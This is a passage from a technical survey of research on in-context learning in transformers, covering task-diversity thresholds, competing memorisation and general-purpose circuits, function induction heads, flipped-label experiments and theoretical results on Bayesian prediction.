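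Goddard and colleagues then combined the two kinds of variety, training networks on between 4 and 2,048 rules from caps of every width. They counted an error below 0.01, on a scale adjusted for the width of the cap, as good generalisation, and found three regimes:

| Regime | New rules inside the cap | Rules far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few training rules | Poor | Poor |
| Many rules, narrow cap | Good | Poor |
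| Many rules, wide cap | Good | Good |

The regime in the middle row is easy to miss when a test draws new rules from the training distribution. A network in this regime would pass, even though the procedure it learned works only for rules similar to those in training.

A network that succeeds on the whole sphere may still fail under other shifts. Networks trained on caps of at least 45° also generalised to arrows shorter than 1, which correspond to smaller targets, but Goddard and colleagues don't claim this for longer arrows. In earlier regression experiments, transformers failed when the targets got larger. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) reported a failure when the inputs changed. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs in that case weren't varied enough, but their own test of this idea showed only a noisy transition.

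Hill and colleagues found that networks trained on a subspace failed on test rules at right angles to the training rules. Goddard and colleagues expect that this lack of similarity explains the failure. Even a narrow cap contains rules that depend at least slightly on every input, whereas a subspace leaves out some directions altogether.

Similar transitions appeared in a classification task, at about 135°, and in a small nonlinear regression task, at about 60° or 135° depending on how the team sampled the rules. The 120° figure is therefore specific to linear rules without noise.

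### Four procedures in one small network

In regression experiments, researchers identify the procedure mainly from the network's predictions. Gibson and colleagues also identified it inside the network, using a setting and four phases of training that *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had described.

The sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next item depends only on the current one. Each chain has a table of probabilities for moving between ten possible items. Before training, the team drew *K* such tables at random and fixed them. A two-layer transformer then learned to predict the next item in sequences from these *K* chains, and was tested separately on sequences from new chains.

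The network can predict the next item in four ways. Gibson and colleagues label the two general procedures "Gen" and the two memorising ones "Mem", adding a 1 if the procedure uses single items or a 2 if it uses neighbouring pairs.

| Procedure | What it takes from the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Item counting (1-Gen) | How often each item occurs | Repeats those frequencies |
| Pair counting (2-Gen) | What has followed the current item | Repeats those frequencies |
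| Recognition from items (1-Mem) | How often each item occurs | Identifies a stored chain and uses its table |
| Recognition from pairs (2-Mem) | How often each pair occurs | Identifies a stored chain and uses its table |

If *n* is the number of times the current item has occurred before and *m* is the number of times B has followed it, the ideal form of pair counting is

$$P(\text{B})=\frac{m+1}{n+10}$$

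The added 1 and 10 keep the estimate cautious when there is little data. Suppose the true probability of B is 0.6, and B has followed the current item in 12 of 20 cases. Pair counting gives 13/30, or 0.43, while a network that has recognised the chain can read 0.6 from its stored table. In Gibson and colleagues' calculations for 128 chains, ideal recognition from pairs came close to its best performance after about 100 items, while ideal pair counting needed about 10,000 to do about as well. If the chain is new, however, recognition gives the wrong table.

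All networks began with item counting. What followed depended on the number of chains:

| Number of training chains | Order in which the procedures appear |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Item counting, recognition from items, recognition from pairs |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Item counting, pair counting, recognition from pairs |
| Above about 7,000 | Item counting, then pair counting for good |

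Both recognition procedures fail on new chains, so only networks in the pair-counting phase predict them well. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation.

Ablating single connections revealed the circuits. In item counting, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first feedforward layer turns this average into a prediction. The current item has almost no effect. Recognition from items uses the same average, but the feedforward layers combine it with the current item to retrieve probabilities from a stored table. Pair counting uses an induction head.

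Recognition from pairs starts in the same way as the induction head, with the first attention layer fetching the previous item at each position. The first feedforward layer then turns each pair of neighbours into a vector λ. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches. It averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second feedforward layer, ψ, combines the average with the current item:

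$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

Here $\hat\pi_n$ is the predicted distribution of the next item. The vector $\varphi_n$ acts as a task vector, much like those researchers have extracted from language models.

The function λ has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABAB and AAABBB contain the same number of A's and B's and differ only in their pairs of adjacent items. If λ added a vector for each item to a vector for its predecessor, the average would capture little more than how often each item appears, so the circuit needs the feedforward layer before the averaging step.

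To test this account, Gibson and colleagues saved the task vectors from sequences of one chain and patched them into sequences of another. The network then predicted the next item from the current item in the new sequence, but used the first chain's table. They got similar results for recognition from items when they patched the output of the first attention layer. This is strong evidence that the later layers use the averaged vector to select the table.

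The task vector might still contain the pair frequencies instead of a chain's identity, so the team trained linear classifiers to read out one or the other. When there were few enough chains, the task vectors revealed the chain's identity better than vectors optimised for pair frequencies would have. The task vectors never showed a comparable advantage for pair frequencies.

A network that uses a task vector hasn't necessarily memorised its tasks. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that had only the averaging circuit and could not form an induction head. When they trained it on enough chains and gave the vector about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair, it predicted new chains almost as well as ideal pair counting. The same kind of circuit can recognise a stored task or estimate a new one, depending on its size and training.

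### Why one circuit wins

When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network learns to recognise chains from their items before it can learn to count pairs. Gibson and colleagues explain this by how long each method takes to learn. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the time needed to form an induction head hardly changes.

They picture the prediction as a mixture of the outputs of two circuits, *a* and *b*:

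$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

If circuit *a* gives the correct next item a probability of 0.3 and circuit *b* gives it 0.2, training raises ϑ. Training corrects circuit *a* in proportion to ϑ and circuit *b* in proportion to 1 − ϑ, so once ϑ reaches 0.9, circuit *b* receives only a tenth of its full correction. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

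This would explain why networks near the threshold differ so much between runs. The team trained 64 networks on 94 chains, each from a different random seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. When the two circuits are nearly equal in strength, small random differences in initial weights and training data can give one an advantage, which the feedback then increases.

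Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing how fast each circuit formed. They first used only a tenth of the training signal that teaches the first attention layer to look at the previous item, and trained for longer to compensate. The network's architecture and its computation at any given weights stayed the same, but pair counting formed more slowly and the threshold roughly doubled. They then gave the second feedforward layer a signal that identified the true chain, which sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

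Slowing pair counting is the cleaner test because it changes only the speed of learning. Adding the identifying signal also changes the problem, since the network no longer has to infer the chain. The researchers checked that neither change had much effect on the speed of the other circuit.

In a separate analysis, Gibson and colleagues examined why the induction head takes a while to form and then appears suddenly. The circuit's two parts, attention to the previous item and matching with the current one, are of little use without each other, so training first passes through a nearly flat region. They found two weak statistical biases that push the parts toward a working circuit. One is that the item just before the current one is slightly more likely than average to come next.

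In a simplified network, this analysis predicts a waiting time proportional to *N*/log *N* for sequences of length *N*. Lengthening sequences from 256 to 1,024 items would roughly triple the wait. Experiments matched this prediction when the network was simple enough, but not when it used rotary position encoding, as the main transformer did. This failure is stronger evidence against the predicted waiting time than against the race, because the race explains the threshold without this formula.

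### When the general procedure disappears

With between about 94 and 7,000 training chains, the induction head forms first but doesn't remain dominant. Recognition from pairs predicts the training chains better because it needs less of each sequence. The slower circuit still receives a weakened training signal, so the network can keep memorising. When the stored tables become accurate enough, the network switches to them and loses its ability to predict new chains.

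Raventós and colleagues saw the same pattern in regression. Below their threshold, the small network's predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, towards the stored-task formula. The time before this turn was roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of rules, so four times as many rules about doubled it.

Gibson and colleagues measured how long pair counting lasted before the training error fell below the best that pair counting can achieve. The duration grew with the number of chains approximately as

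$$\Delta\tau\propto (K_2-K)^{-2},\qquad K_2\approx 7{,}000$$

On this fit, pair counting would last about 25 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 2,000. The duration becomes infinite at $K_2$, so a network trained on more than $K_2$ chains should never go back to memorising. A second estimate of $K_2$ came from the share of chains that a network eventually memorises. That share started to fall at about 256 training chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both extrapolate beyond the measurements.

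The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity rather than speed. In the reduced network, adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference, but removing a layer from the part that turns the task vector into probabilities lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. Retrieving the right table is therefore harder than identifying the chain. A similar capacity limit could also explain why larger networks in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues needed more rules before they switched to ridge regression.

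Researchers had seen in-context learning fade in image classification before anyone traced these circuits. In the standard experiment, each prompt contains eight labelled images of handwritten characters and one image to label. Labels stay the same throughout training, so the network can either look for a similar image in the prompt or memorize the labels, which is called in-weights learning. Researchers test in-context learning by assigning new labels at random within each prompt, and in-weights learning by leaving the relevant character out of the prompt.

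*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning peaked in this setting and then declined as in-weights learning slowly replaced it. An earlier experiment had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps. The decline occurred even when every prompt contained a relevant example, so the network could have kept using the prompt. The training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only this error would not notice that the network was losing its ability to use new labels.

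In-context learning does not always fade as training continues. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) proposes that it generally fades when it becomes less accurate than in-weights learning. It did not fade in a synthetic task where every example in the prompt was relevant. In an image task where half the examples were relevant, it declined, but some of it remained after millions of steps.

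Memorisation also does not always replace in-context learning completely. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the network ended up with a combination of the two, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning. This strategy competed with in-context learning but also shared parts of its circuit, so one could help the other develop. It may therefore be too simple to describe the strategies as separate circuits in strict competition, at least for this task.

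In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict between in-weights and in-context learning to the way transformers represent images and context together. In their classification networks, good in-weights learning was associated with vectors that clearly separated the characters, and good in-context learning with vectors that separated the labels given in the prompt, but the networks rarely achieved both. A network they built to encode the examples and the query separately did well on both tests. This supports their explanation, though they tested the new design only on synthetic tasks with a single value as the answer.

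Their results also show that model size has no uniform effect. Networks with 12 layers were better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than networks with four. Raventós and colleagues found the reverse tendency in small regression networks, which were more likely to keep using stored rules when they had extra layers. Goddard and colleagues found that depth had no effect on their angle. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the image encoder had a larger effect than depth. Increasing its output from 64 to 512 dimensions almost eliminated in-context learning, even though another layer reduced the vectors back to 64 dimensions before they entered the transformer. The researchers suspect that a network doesn't use the prompt when the image alone contains enough information.

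### Competition or a trade-off with complexity

The race explanation attributes the choice of procedure to how fast each circuit develops. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes it to a trade-off between loss (prediction error) and complexity. Its framework predicts a network's behaviour throughout training without using the weights.

A simple version of such a trade-off shows how the explanations differ. Suppose that after *n* training prompts a network prefers stored tasks if their total advantage in loss *L* exceeds their extra complexity *C*:

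$$n\,(L_{\text{general}}-L_{\text{stored}})>C_{\text{stored}}-C_{\text{general}}$$

Storing *M* linear rules with 8 weights each takes 8*M* numbers, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same size. As *M* grows, storing the tasks becomes more complex and its accuracy advantage shrinks, so training should favour the general procedure when there are enough different tasks. But even a small accuracy advantage eventually outweighs the complexity as *n* grows, so the trade-off predicts that a general procedure can appear first and later give way to memorisation.

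Weight decay fits this account, since it penalises large weights and lowered the threshold for ridge regression. Other results fit less well. Above the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, more training prompts made the network more like ridge regression, whereas in the simple version of the account they should always favour stored tasks. This conflict would disappear if the network could store only a limited number of tasks, because the stored-task procedure would then no longer have the lower loss.

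Gibson and colleagues provide more direct evidence for competition. When they slowed one part of the induction head, the lower threshold doubled, even though the loss and complexity of the finished procedures didn't change. A trade-off based only on loss and complexity also doesn't explain why identically built networks split into two groups near that threshold.

The explanations are compatible if more complex procedures take longer to learn, and a network presumably does need longer to learn many tables than a few. Competition would then determine which procedure appears first, and loss and capacity would determine which one remains. Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds support this division, but the evidence comes from a two-layer network with only a few available procedures.

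## What pretrained language models do with unfamiliar tasks

Researchers test whether pretrained language models can learn a new rule from a prompt by using rules that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. Some add an odd step to a familiar task, and others contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

### Off-by-one addition

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", each answer is one more than the true sum, so a model that follows the pattern should answer 7 instead of 6. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Ye, Jia and Ren gave six open models up to 32 examples of such sums. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 14B. The right answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models couldn't get it by copying one. All six models picked up the altered rule to some extent and improved with more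 examples. With eight examples, Llama 3 and Phi-4 were almost always right.

The team then traced the extra 1 through Gemma 2 with path patching, a form of activation patching that tests individual connections. This method runs the model once on ordinary sums and once on off-by-one sums. It then inserts a head's output from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run, but lets the change reach only one target, such as the final prediction or a later head. If the answer moves from 7 back towards 6, that connection helped carry the extra 1.

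Let *F* be the model's score for 6 minus its score for 7. The effect of a patch is

$$r=\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}}-F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

Suppose *F* is −4 in the off-by-one run and 6 in the ordinary run. A patch that raises −4 to −1 has an effect of 3/(−10), or −30%. At −100%, the model prefers 6 as strongly as it does after ordinary sums. The strongest connections led to three groups of heads:

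| Group | Where the heads attend | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From each example's answer to the "=" before it | Register that the answer differs from the ordinary sum |
| Function induction heads | From the last "=" to the examples' answers | Bring the extra 1 to the new sum |
| Consolidation heads | To the current token and the start of the prompt | Combine the information into a prediction |

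Ye and colleagues propose that at the "=" after "1+1", the model has already computed 2 as a tentative answer. A previous-token head carries information about this answer to the next position, which contains a 3, and the difference can be calculated there. At the last "=", the function induction heads retrieve this difference and apply it to the new tentative answer, 6. An ordinary induction head is wired in much the same way, but it retrieves a token to repeat rather than a change to apply. The patching supports the connections between the groups of heads, but it remains a hypothesis that the model computes tentative answers and compares them with the answers in the prompt.

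With 16 examples, Gemma 2 got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a run on ordinary addition, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The model therefore needs the function induction heads to change the result, but not to add.

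To find out what each head contributes, the team ran the model on prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which it would normally complete with 3, and added the heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts. They included three more heads with weaker effects, for a total of nine. For an input *x*, one head raised the score of *x* + 1, another lowered the score of *x* − 1, a third raised the scores of all digits above *x*, and a fourth lowered the score of *x*. Together, the nine heads' outputs amounted to adding 1.

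Function induction heads carry a task to the end of the prompt, as function-vector heads do. But the two sets don't overlap in Llama 2 7B, where the function-vector heads lie before layer 20 and the function induction heads lie in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads are a variant for tasks with several steps, where the model must compute a result before it can change it. They also found all three groups of heads in Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral, although the signals for Mistral's consolidation heads were weaker.

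### The same heads in other tasks

The researchers next removed Gemma 2's six heads in four other tasks:

| Task | Ordinary version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer: (B) | Answer: (C) |
| Caesar cipher | c → c | c → e |
| Addition in base 8 | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

In every case, accuracy on the altered version dropped substantially and the model moved back towards ordinary answers. Some accuracy remained in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute there. The heads' outputs also changed with the size of the shift, and one head mainly supported shifts of two in either direction. The model therefore takes the size of the shift from the examples rather than just switching on a fixed "+1".

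Gemma 2 can apply a shift to the ordinary answer, but in base 8 addition it mostly failed to learn when to apply it. In base 8, the digits run from 0 to 7, so 5+6 is written 13 instead of 11. For the sums in the test, the right answer is the ordinary one plus 2 if the last digits carry, and the ordinary one if they don't. With 32 examples, Gemma 2 correctly gave the ordinary answer in 93% of the sums without a carry. When there was a carry, it was right in 14% of cases where only the last digit had to change, as from 41 to 43, and in 16% where both digits had to change, as from 48 to 50.

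### Choosing among known functions

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. They conclude that a model selects the kind of function from its training that best fits the examples, then adjusts it to them, without learning a new kind. (This is not the team that studied how the examples in a function vector add up.)

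Researchers trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture, each on one family of rules (linear rules, quadratic rules or small neural networks) with inputs of 20 numbers, and tested each network on all three families. A network's error was close to zero on the family it was trained on. On another family, given enough examples, its error approached that of a model from its own training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. A network trained on linear rules thus treated a quadratic rule as if it were linear.

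When a linear model with 20 weights has exactly 20 examples, it can fit them all exactly, including any variation that doesn't follow a linear rule, and its error on new inputs is often very large. The networks trained on linear and quadratic rules both showed the same peak in error at 20 examples when the task was unfamiliar. A shared error pattern like this is better evidence of a shared procedure than low error would be, although the tests with enlarged targets showed that such networks can differ from exact solvers elsewhere.

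The researchers then trained one network on all three families and tested it on four new ones, including cubic rules and sums of linear and quadratic rules. It did about as well on each as the best of the three single-family networks. This result is the basis for the claim that models tend to use the training function with the lowest "test error", which here means error on the examples in the prompt, which are part of the model's input.

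An idealised analysis adds a second preference. Suppose the predictor mixes the tasks it met in training. If π is a task's weight before the prompt and $\tilde\pi$ its weight afterwards, then for two tasks α and β

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\exp(\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w)$$

The term $\Psi_w$ favours the task with the lower error on the examples, as in the stored-task formula for regression. The term $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose training inputs resemble those in the prompt. Because a predictor of this kind adds the two terms, it can choose the task that fits the examples worse when the prompt's inputs resemble that task's training inputs.

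Wang and colleagues also doubt that success with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar" for film reviews, shows that a model has learned a new task. They trained networks to compute a linear function and then look up the label that the prompt attached to the result. Training on more labels helped the networks handle labels they had not seen in training. But when the function became quadratic, this no longer helped, even though the labels were in the prompt. A language model that sorts reviews into "foo" and "bar" may likewise judge sentiment as usual and then look up the matching label.

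Their tests of Llama 3 8B point the same way:

- In one test, a random linear map assigned word vectors to ten labels. The model stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. It did far better when the same ten pairs were repeated, so that it only had to look up an earlier answer. A network trained specifically on the classification task could do it, so the task is learnable, but that doesn't show that a prompt alone contains enough information for a model without such training.
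- In another test, the answer was a familiar one spelled backwards, such as the reversed antonym of a word. The model more often reversed the word in the question. It seldom did either.
- When sentences could be sorted by sentiment, type or location and the labels were meaningless strings, more examples led the model to the right criterion. All three criteria were presumably familiar.

### Whether composition explains both results

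The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Off-by-one addition combines two operations that certainly appear in a language model's training data, adding and counting up by one. The examples only have to show that the shift comes after the addition and how large it is. If a model selects operations rather than whole tasks, it can combine familiar ones to perform an unfamiliar task, and both studies' observations can be correct.

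However, a model that can do two tasks separately may not be able to combine them. Wang and colleagues' mixed network had learned linear and quadratic rules, but on their sum it did no better than a network trained on a single family. Llama 3 can name antonyms but rarely spelled them backwards, perhaps because reversing letters is hard for a model that processes text in pieces larger than single letters. Gemma 2 can add 2 and carry digits, but it mostly failed at "add 2 if the digits carry".

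The successful cases share a simple structure, in which the model completes a familiar task and then shifts every answer by the same amount. Ordinary text also contains many examples of one operation following another, whereas the small networks were never trained on a combined rule, so their failure is weak evidence about language models. Composition explains off-by-one addition well, but so far it doesn't predict which other combinations a model will manage.

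The result also falls between task recognition and rule fitting. Gemma 2 recognises addition and estimates the size of a shift from the examples. Estimating one number in a known formula is a limited kind of fitting, far short of inferring an arbitrary rule.

### Labels that contradict what a model knows

Researchers have tested the influence of prior knowledge more directly by giving familiar inputs wrong labels. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that this reduced performance only slightly across 12 models, including GPT-3. The result suggested that examples mainly help a model recognise the task. But random labels follow no consistent rule that could conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

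*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested whether models follow the examples in a prompt by flipping the examples' labels, so that positive reviews were labeled negative. Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. With 16 examples per class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, which means it followed the flipped rule in more than three quarters of cases. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance.

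Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge appears with scale. Larger models also lost less accuracy when arbitrary labels replaced the usual ones. Both results show that some models use the pairing of inputs and labels, which recognition in Pan and colleagues' strict sense would not require. They don't show that the models fitted a new rule, because it would be enough to judge sentiment as usual and then reverse the answer, which is another simple composition.

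Also in 2023, Halawi and colleagues looked for the model components that act on wrong labels. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports that they found that "false induction heads" in late layers copied misleading labels from the examples, and that the effect weakened when the labels were unrelated to the task. In this account, a model can give a wrong answer by copying a label even if it has already computed the right answer.

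### Labels in newer models

These early experiments used models that are now outdated, and more recent tests mostly cover small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight flipped examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its last column gives the share of answers that matched the flipped rule.

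| Task | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Followed flipped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| News topics | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| Duplicate questions | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On film reviews, the model did not consistently keep to its prior knowledge or follow the examples. On duplicate questions, examples with flipped labels raised accuracy by 31 points, which suggests that they still helped the model recognise the task.

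Krishna Kumar's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The figures in the last column are better evidence, but the test was harder than the 2023 one. It used fewer examples, and the model was told to classify sentiment, which the flipped examples contradicted. The loss on sentiment tasks grew from 5–10 points with one example to over 40 with eight, so more examples might have produced a clearer reversal.

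*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with other architectures and reports a more positive result. On tasks that depend on understanding a given text, such as detecting hate speech, all the models got better at following the flipped rule when they received flipped examples, and attention-based models improved most as the number of examples grew. This is compatible with Krishna Kumar's figures, since a model can get better at following the rule and still follow it unreliably.

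Liu tested an extreme case in six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to identify animals from descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models identified at most 12% of dogs correctly, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" examples and one "dog", but none with eight "cat" examples. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

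Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers, which fits the nonsense result well. But eight examples labelled "cat" are also good evidence for the rule "always answer cat", so a model that answers "cat" may be making a reasonable inference from the examples.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the right answer could be read from the middle layers in nearly every case, whatever the labels. With eight "cat" examples, the later layers reduced this share to 0%. This resembles the overwriting that Halawi and colleagues described, but balanced examples also ended at only 49%, so the later layers lost much of the answer even without misleading labels. Patching provides stronger evidence. In Pythia-1B, inserting attention outputs from a prompt with correct labels into three layers recovered 98% of the lost probability.

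No comparable flipped-label test of the leading models of 2026 seems to be available. The nearest evidence concerns false passages, which assert a fact instead of demonstrating a rule. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models questions about news events with a passage that supported a wrong answer. The table shows how often two OpenAI models adopted that answer under two prompts. The neutral prompt allowed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge. The other prompt told it to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain.

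| Model | Events before the training cutoff, neutral prompt | Same events, "check the passage" | Events after the cutoff, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |

Prior knowledge gave some protection, since both models adopted fewer false answers about events from before the cutoff. But the instruction to check the passage also made the passage the main source, which removed much of that protection, especially for questions the models could answer on their own. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge restored 82.5–98.9% of the displaced answers across the five models tested. The balance between knowledge and prompt therefore depends partly on how the instructions are worded. These results don't show whether wording has as much influence over how models use worked examples.

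*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge supplied in long documents in the prompt. Ten models solved 17.2% of them on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) classified the tasks' requirements and found that 71.6% are stated outright, while only 2.0% are implied by examples. Low scores on CL-bench therefore mostly reflect trouble finding and following stated requirements, and they reveal little about how models learn from examples.

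### A large test under shifted prompts

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger test of how models learn rules from examples, with 1.89 million predictions for each of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks included deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, checking a path through a maze and tracking the balance of a vending machine. The inputs were strings of symbols with little natural language, and prompts contained up to 100 examples.

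Random generators produced the inputs for each task. To create a shift, de Wynter changed the generators' probabilities for the test items but not for the examples. The largest difference in probability ranged from 0 to 0.85. Each task's rule stayed the same, so this is a covariate shift with a shifted query, not a task shift.

More examples generally helped, and average scores mostly peaked at 50 to 100. Adding examples also shrank the differences between models and between prompts. With enough examples, even instructions made of random words worked almost as well as meaningful ones, so the models must have learned much of the task from the examples. But accuracy varied widely between related tasks. With the best prompts, it averaged 94% for finding a pattern in a string and 63% for checking a route through a maze, where guessing would give about 50%. Simple methods such as decision trees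 beat the models' average in half of the tasks where the two were compared.

Accuracy fell as the test inputs differed more from the examples. With chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, the decline was about three and a half times as steep as with examples alone. De Wynter infers that models learn statistical patterns in the prompt instead of the relations that define the task, and calls in-context learning a real but fragile form of learning.

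The figures support a milder version of this claim. The average slopes were only slightly negative, and some scores were already too low for a shift to reduce them much. Accuracy also has further to fall with prompts that perform well. The study examines only outputs, so it can't show whether a model that fails has fitted the wrong rule or applied the right one badly. It also excludes reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to remain sensitive to shifts.

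In one side experiment, GPT-4o received examples that all had the negative label, and its average accuracy matched or exceeded its accuracy with ordinary examples. Liu's small base models had collapsed. GPT-4o is larger and instruction-tuned, and its prompts specified the answer format, so any of these differences could explain the contrasting results.

### Information that does not decide the answer

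A model can also fail on an unfamiliar task even when the relevant information has reached its internal state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish between pieces of a prompt that act as rules for how to respond and pieces that act as evidence the response should agree with.

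To isolate a role's effect, they changed only the text in that role, for example by replacing one rule with another, and compared the residual streams. Inserting the difference into a run with the altered text restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence. The difference therefore contains information that later layers can use.

They then measured how much of that information attention carries directly to each decision. For a span of text at positions *S*, its contribution at layer ℓ and position *i* is

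$$B_{\ell,i}=\sum_{a}\sum_{s\in S}\alpha^{(a)}_{i\leftarrow s}\,V^{(a)}_{\ell,s}\,W^{(a)}_O$$

This is the ordinary output of the attention heads *a*, with shares α and values *V*, but counting only the positions in the span. If ψ is the log-probability of the next token, a small change in the contribution alters it by about

$$\nabla\psi\cdot\Delta B=\|\nabla\psi\|\,\|\Delta B\|\cos\theta$$

The first factor is how sensitive the prediction is to this part of the computation, the second is how much the contribution changes, and θ is the angle between the two directions. A strong internal signal can have little effect if later layers are insensitive to it or it points in an unhelpful direction. Effects from different layers can also cancel out.

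When the model had followed a rule successfully, removing the rule's contribution changed the chosen token in 76–84% of cases, compared with 17–32% for removing the contribution of other text. Where the model had chosen wrongly, the researchers added extra copies of the evidence's or rule's contribution. Doubling the evidence's contribution made the model switch to the supported fact in 43.7% of cases. In real hallucinations from a collection of annotated model answers, quadrupling it corrected 32.5% of the choices, compared with 5% for a random change of the same size. Strengthening a rule's contribution did not correct any choices, even at 16 times the original strength.

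The corrected evidence choices support the claim that information can be present without determining the output, because strengthening an existing signal was enough to change the answer. The failed rule choices are harder to interpret. The wrong token led by a much larger margin in these cases, and the model may never have computed what the rule required at that point. In experiments on task vectors, Li and colleagues similarly found that information could be present without being used.

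## What theorems guarantee under a shift

A theorem covers every prompt that meets its assumptions, including prompts that no one has tested. Theorists have proved that weights exist that implement many algorithms, that an ideally trained network would make Bayesian predictions, that training leads very small networks to particular weights, and that the error under a shift stays within certain limits. Most of these results assume networks and data far simpler than those of a language model.

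### Weights that could do the job

According to Zhang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can implement various statistical learning algorithms and procedures for choosing between them. Such a procedure could fit a straight line and a parabola to some of the examples, test both on the rest and keep the one that fits better. A network that ran it would handle a shift from lines to parabolas. Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof by Yun and colleagues that, under some assumptions, transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences.

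These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training only lowers the error on the training prompts, and many different weights may do that equally well. For example, a network that stores the variance of the training inputs can do almost as well in training as one that computes the variance from each prompt, but the network with the stored variance fails when the inputs double. An existence theorem therefore guarantees nothing about how a trained network behaves under a shift. A proof that no weights can work is more informative, because it also applies to every trained network.

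### Bayesian prediction as the ideal

The stored-task formula for regression is one case of Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each possible task, called the prior, and updates it using the examples to get the posterior. It then averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

In 2021, Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference about a concept that the examples and the query share. According to Zhang and colleagues, the proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the training data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next word.

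A more general theorem doesn't depend on the type of data. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, consider tasks θ with a prior π, and a prompt with examples from one task. Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The predictor with the lowest average loss is

$$P_{\text{ideal}}(y)=\sum_{\theta}w_\theta\,P_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad w_\theta\propto\pi(\theta)\prod_i P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

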